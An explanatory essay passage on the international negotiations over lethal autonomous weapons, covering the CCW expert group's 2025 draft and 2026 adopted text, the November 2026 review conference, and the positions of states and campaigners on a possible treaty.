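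The medical comparison fails in two ways. A patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas the commander's directive puts somebody else's life at risk. A doctor at the bedside can also check whether the patient's condition is the one she had in mind when she wrote her directive, but nobody makes this check for the drone. If the farmers start harvesting a day early, the drone will carry out an instruction that the commander would have withdrawn at once. Devitt concedes that a directive may not fully explain behaviour that nobody expected, and regards it as an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. She presents her proposal as a method and leaves the legal requirements to others.

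Commanders facing jamming sometimes also have an alternative to autonomous drones. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot keeps video and control until impact. The cable limits the range and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot. But a commander who could have used such a drone would find it harder to argue that supervision was not feasible.

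Setting limits before launch can become a formality, just as pressing an approval button can. An officer who sends out 40 drones a day may copy yesterday's area and time limit into today's form without checking them. Her superiors can find out whether the limits work only if somebody records what the drones hit, and there are reasons to doubt that armies reliably do this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The survey asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them at an early stage, about the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's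 inspector general reported in May that funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended and that the senior committee on the subject had stopped meeting.

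## What have governments agreed about combat robots, and where do they disagree?

Governments agree that the law of war already applies to combat robots, that people remain responsible for using them, and that some human control and judgement is necessary. They disagree about whether to turn any of this into a treaty. In September 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a non-binding text on these weapons. In November they gave themselves two years to develop an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

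### How the talks reached a text

The CCW is a framework treaty to which governments add a protocol for each kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks back to 2013, when the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings starting in 2014. In 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies in full, humans stay responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should review new weapons. Governments could accept the principles easily because they set no specific limits on commanders.

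Governments found it much harder to agree on anything firmer. At the review conference of December 2021, most countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty, and Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing it. Two years later, the parties asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same draft.

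### The draft of December 2025

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, revised a draft known as the "rolling text" between sessions. The version dated 18 December 2025 forbids the use of an autonomous weapon if, in the circumstances, its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war).

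Suppose the commander's army had tested her drone properly at harvest. The clause would forbid the flight because she could anticipate its effects, about two wrongful attacks per flight, but could not limit them as the law requires. If nobody had tested the drone near tractors, the clause would forbid the flight because she could not anticipate its effects. She could still use the drone over an empty desert. These results are sensible, but because the clause says "as required by IHL", every hard case still depends on existing law. Lawyers who disagree about the spring flight, with its 18% chance of a wrongful attack, would still disagree.

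The clause is also narrower than the ban the ICRC wants, which would cover weapons unpredictable by design. Under the draft, an army could buy an unpredictable drone and keep it for a place where it could be used lawfully, such as a desert. Under another clause, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully, apart from a few for training and countermeasures. That clause would rarely apply, because an army can use nearly any weapon lawfully somewhere.

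The draft's measures for keeping control are recommendations, introduced by "should". States should make sure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The group had already listed such limits in 2023, in the document described by Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The draft gives no figures, so a hundred square kilometres for two hours and ten thousand square kilometres for a week would both count as limits. No single figure would suit both a village and the open sea, but without figures it is hard to show that a state has ignored the advice.

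Another recommendation is to keep these weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". Read literally, this would rule out attacks on people, since soldiers are not objects. This is the closest the draft came to the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A government that opposed such a limit could argue that the drafters meant lawful targets in general.

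States should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This clearly covers a drone that extends its own search area or adds lorries to its list of targets. It is less clear whether it covers a drone whose orders remain "armoured vehicles" but whose network adjusts in flight and begins to classify tractors with raised loaders as armoured vehicles. The drone would then attack different things even though the wording of its orders had not changed. A rule against changing any targeting software during a mission would have closed this gap.

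States should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" means that a drone with no radio meets this standard if it blows itself up when its battery runs out, even though farmers would be in danger until then.

Under the draft's accountability clauses, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability for the use of these weapons and have internal procedures for investigating incidents. But the duty to hold individuals accountable is tied to states' existing obligations, and nobody is convicted under existing law for an honest mistake, so the clauses do not make anyone guilty who would not have been guilty before. The investigations might do more good, although the draft would not oblige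 a state to publish their results or to keep the drone's data.

### What changed by September 2026

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September, two days before the end. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made with speech recognition, records his reasons for the changes. He deleted the paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" might weaken duties that states already have. His reasoning was sound, but the text no longer covered the subject. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

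The delegates stopped the clock on the evening of Friday 4 September, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. They adopted the text early the next morning, so the chair dates it to the 4th and campaigners to the 5th. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as the group's final report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text describes autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch also lists what Russia, the United States and others weakened. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records other gaps that delegates described at a preparatory meeting the following week.

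| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States "shall refrain" from it | The chair deleted the paragraph |
| Weapons that change their own mission | Not "significantly", without human intervention | France listed such limits among the missing elements |
| Reviews of modified weapons | States should review important changes | France listed them as missing; the United States said the group had needed more time |
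| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that the text covers | International law, in particular the law of war | Only the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure "due regard" for them | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed, according to Human Rights Watch |

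France's complaint about weapons that change their own mission matters most for drones that learn. Turkey was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters a few hours before adoption, so delegates apparently dropped or weakened the limit that evening.

The new word order in the fourth row is also a concession. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports an earlier American objection that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not something the law of war requires. The Americans added that states understood the term differently, and that treating judgement and control as one standard would leave more room for different readings. In the new phrase, "human" applies only to judgement. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise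 the control. Italy added that they may do so directly or indirectly. Limits that a commander sets before launch could therefore count as control, even if she cannot contact the drone afterwards.

The definition became clearer, at least as the chair explained it. A system is covered if it can identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its makers designed it for, so a piloted drone that can be switched to autonomous attack would qualify. The chair also said that ordering a weapon to attack a category, such as armoured vehicles, does not take it outside the definition, because the machine still decides which objects to hit. Ordering it to attack a particular formation that soldiers have identified themselves is different. The commander's drone is covered when she sends it to search farmland for armour, but perhaps not when she sends it after one column that she has watched on the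 northern road, although a tractor among those tanks would be in just as much danger.

### The four missing words

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of these words was in the December draft. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair presented that draft's changes to observers in January. Some of the words evidently came back during 2026. On 3 September Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability, and the chair said he had clarified a paragraph containing terms that some delegations did not regard as agreed terms of the law of war.

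The text is not binding, so the deletion did not change the law. A commander had the same legal duties on 6 September as a week earlier, but she had less guidance, and how much less depends on the word.

Predictability is still partly required. An attacker must have a reasonable idea of a weapon's effects before using it, and the chair said the final text requires that people can understand those effects in different circumstances. Reliability is less well protected, because the law of war sets no failure rate and the text no longer lists reliability as a quality that armies should ensure. Careless testing can still put commanders in breach of the law, but they may find this out only after someone has died.

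The other two words have no real equivalent in the rules on attacks. Those rules do not require anyone to explain why a weapon selected a target, so an army may lawfully use a drone with an excellent track record even if nobody understands how it works. Traceability means being able to follow an outcome back through the software, the settings and the people involved. If the drone kills the farmer, investigators need to know which version of the software it carried, what it detected and who approved its target profile. States already have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes, but that duty does not clearly oblige them to build weapons that keep such records, and an army without them could truthfully tell investigators that it does not know.

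The deletion might also affect how a later treaty is interpreted. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows lawyers to consult the drafting history when a treaty's wording is ambiguous, so a state could argue that governments considered a duty to make weapons explainable and rejected it. That argument should be weak, because the group adopted the text without prejudice to future discussions, and some delegations objected only that the words had no agreed meaning. Their objection is reasonable, since a programmer and a judge may want different things from an "explanation", but it is a better reason to define the words than to delete them.

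### Turkey's reading

Shortly before the adoption, the Turkish delegate said that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not change existing ones, according to the United Nations transcript, which is also automatic and unofficial. Turkey reads "must" in the text as describing each state's existing duties, which differ because some states, including Turkey, have not joined Additional Protocol I. It also said that "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond the existing law of war and does not require constant direct human control, and that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The chair agreed to include the statement in the record.

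Turkey is right that the text creates no obligations, and some supporters of a treaty said the same. Panama called the elements non-binding, and France reminded colleagues that they had no mandate to write a treaty.

More contentiously, Turkey said that accepting the word "must" did not mean accepting that the paragraphs reflect customary law. A state may explain its vote this way, but it cannot change what custom already requires, so Turkish commanders must still distinguish soldiers from civilians. The statement matters more for rules whose customary status is doubtful, such as the duty to review new weapons, because nobody can cite Turkey's vote as evidence that it accepts them as custom.

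### The conference of November 2026

The review conference opened on 16 November with a choice between starting negotiations and continuing discussions. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots jointly asked for a mandate to complete a new protocol within one year.

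Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the delegates finished at nearly 4:45 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

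The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on Swiss broadcasting, uses "develop" instead. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". A News reported that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

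The parties also used the word "elaborate" in 2021, when they told the same group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and no treaty followed. This time, however, the mandate is to elaborate an instrument, not just "possible measures", as in 2021, or the "elements" of an instrument, as in 2023. The group now has an agreed text and a deadline, so Max Tegmark, founder of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, was too harsh when he complained that states had agreed just to talk for the fourteenth year. But the same countries can block the result in 2028, and the new mandate gives them no additional reason not to.

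Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity. Rain Liivoja, an expert on the law of war, described the decision as one that nobody wanted but everyone could grudgingly live with.

### What each side wants

The United States holds that the law of war already governs these weapons and that governments should explain in detail how it applies. In September the US delegation praised the new definition and the paragraphs on control and judgement. It asked for more meeting days each year, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding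 international rules. The Americans have a point that vague new terms can cause more disputes than they settle, but national guidelines leave each army to decide whether it has followed them.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons. It expects these weapons to reduce harm to civilians, although nobody has yet shown that they do. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

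Israel opposed binding commitments in November, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). At earlier CCW meetings, its delegates argued that existing law was adequate and that autonomous weapons might make attacks more precise. The argument resembles Russia's and has the same weakness.

India and China stand somewhere between the camps. India called the September text a balanced foundation and wanted to continue discussing it, but warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states face different security conditions. China favours further rules within the CCW. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the states seeking a new treaty, but one that would ban only the use of the weapons, leaving China free to develop and build them.

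States that want a treaty say a decade of discussion has prepared the ground for one. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. South Africa said going back to discussion would be hard to justify. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that mixed binding and political commitments. Panama doubted the expert group was worth its cost if it would only repeat itself, and suggested cutting its meetings to five days a year.

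Counts of support vary because they measure different things. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them CCW parties. By September Human Rights Watch counted 76 such states, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority. In October 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. Such a vote commits a government to little. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but only 74 had joined it by late 2025.

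The ICRC has no vote, but many governments defer to it on the law of war. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), written before the conference, described the meeting as a chance to start negotiating a new protocol. The ICRC wants binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The September text falls well short of this. The main obstacle is the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because armies would have to give up weapons that current law, on most readings, sometimes allows them to use.

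### Civilian AI law and the 2023 declaration

No other rules are likely to fill the gap before 2028. The EU's AI Act, the most detailed law on AI, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it can apply when police use a surveillance drone borrowed from an army. EU lawmakers excluded military systems partly because they considered public international law a better framework for AI and lethal force, which leaves the matter to the same international process that has just postponed its decision. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can join, also excludes national defence.

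In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though Russia and China have not. It covers testing, training, legal review and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An army that followed these useful commitments would probably have tested the commander's drone at harvest. But the declaration is voluntary, so a state does not break the law by ignoring it.

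### A treaty without the great military powers

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch proposed this in 2021. Supporters could also go through the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three.

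Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party may also propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a conference if a majority of the parties agree. A majority is 65 states, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 in favour of negotiations. Panama suggested looking into this option. The conference would probably still decide by consensus, so a single state could block the protocol.

The states most likely to use combat robots would stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, just as the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined the mine ban. Negotiating within the CCW only partly solves this, because its protocols bind only the states that accept them. Israel, for example, is a party to the CCW but not to its protocol on incendiary weapons. If the expert group produced a binding protocol in 2028, the United States could help write it and then decline to join. Iran, a major maker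 of armed drones, is not a party to the CCW at all.

The CCW provides a text that the great powers have accepted, including a definition and a statement on human control. If treaty supporters left to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, the United States and Russia could say that it had nothing to do with them. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned that moving the talks would deepen divisions. Russia, South Korea and India gave similar warnings, though Russia's is easier to discount because it opposes binding rules in any forum.

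Treaties can influence states that refuse to sign them. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. This influence is limited. In 2023 the American government sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its stocks. Members may also leave a treaty when a non-member threatens them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew from the mine ban, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026.

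How much states would give up by joining a treaty depends on what it bans. If it banned only flights like the one over harvest fields, which are already unlawful, members would give up nothing they are now allowed to do, but the explicit rule would help their courts and weapons buyers. If it also banned robots that attack soldiers, a member fighting a non-member would lose a weapon that its enemy could still use. Small states with no such enemy would probably sign, but Ukraine and Russia's other neighbours might not.

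The supporters' best course is probably to keep working on the CCW text until 2028 while preparing to negotiate elsewhere if the talks fail. This would keep the great powers' agreement on a definition, and the prospect of a treaty written without them might make those powers more flexible. But armies would have two more years to build and use the weapons, and rules are harder to agree on once armies depend on what the rules would forbid. To reduce this problem, the supporters could begin drafting the outside treaty now, starting with the limits on self-modifying weapons that France said in September were missing.
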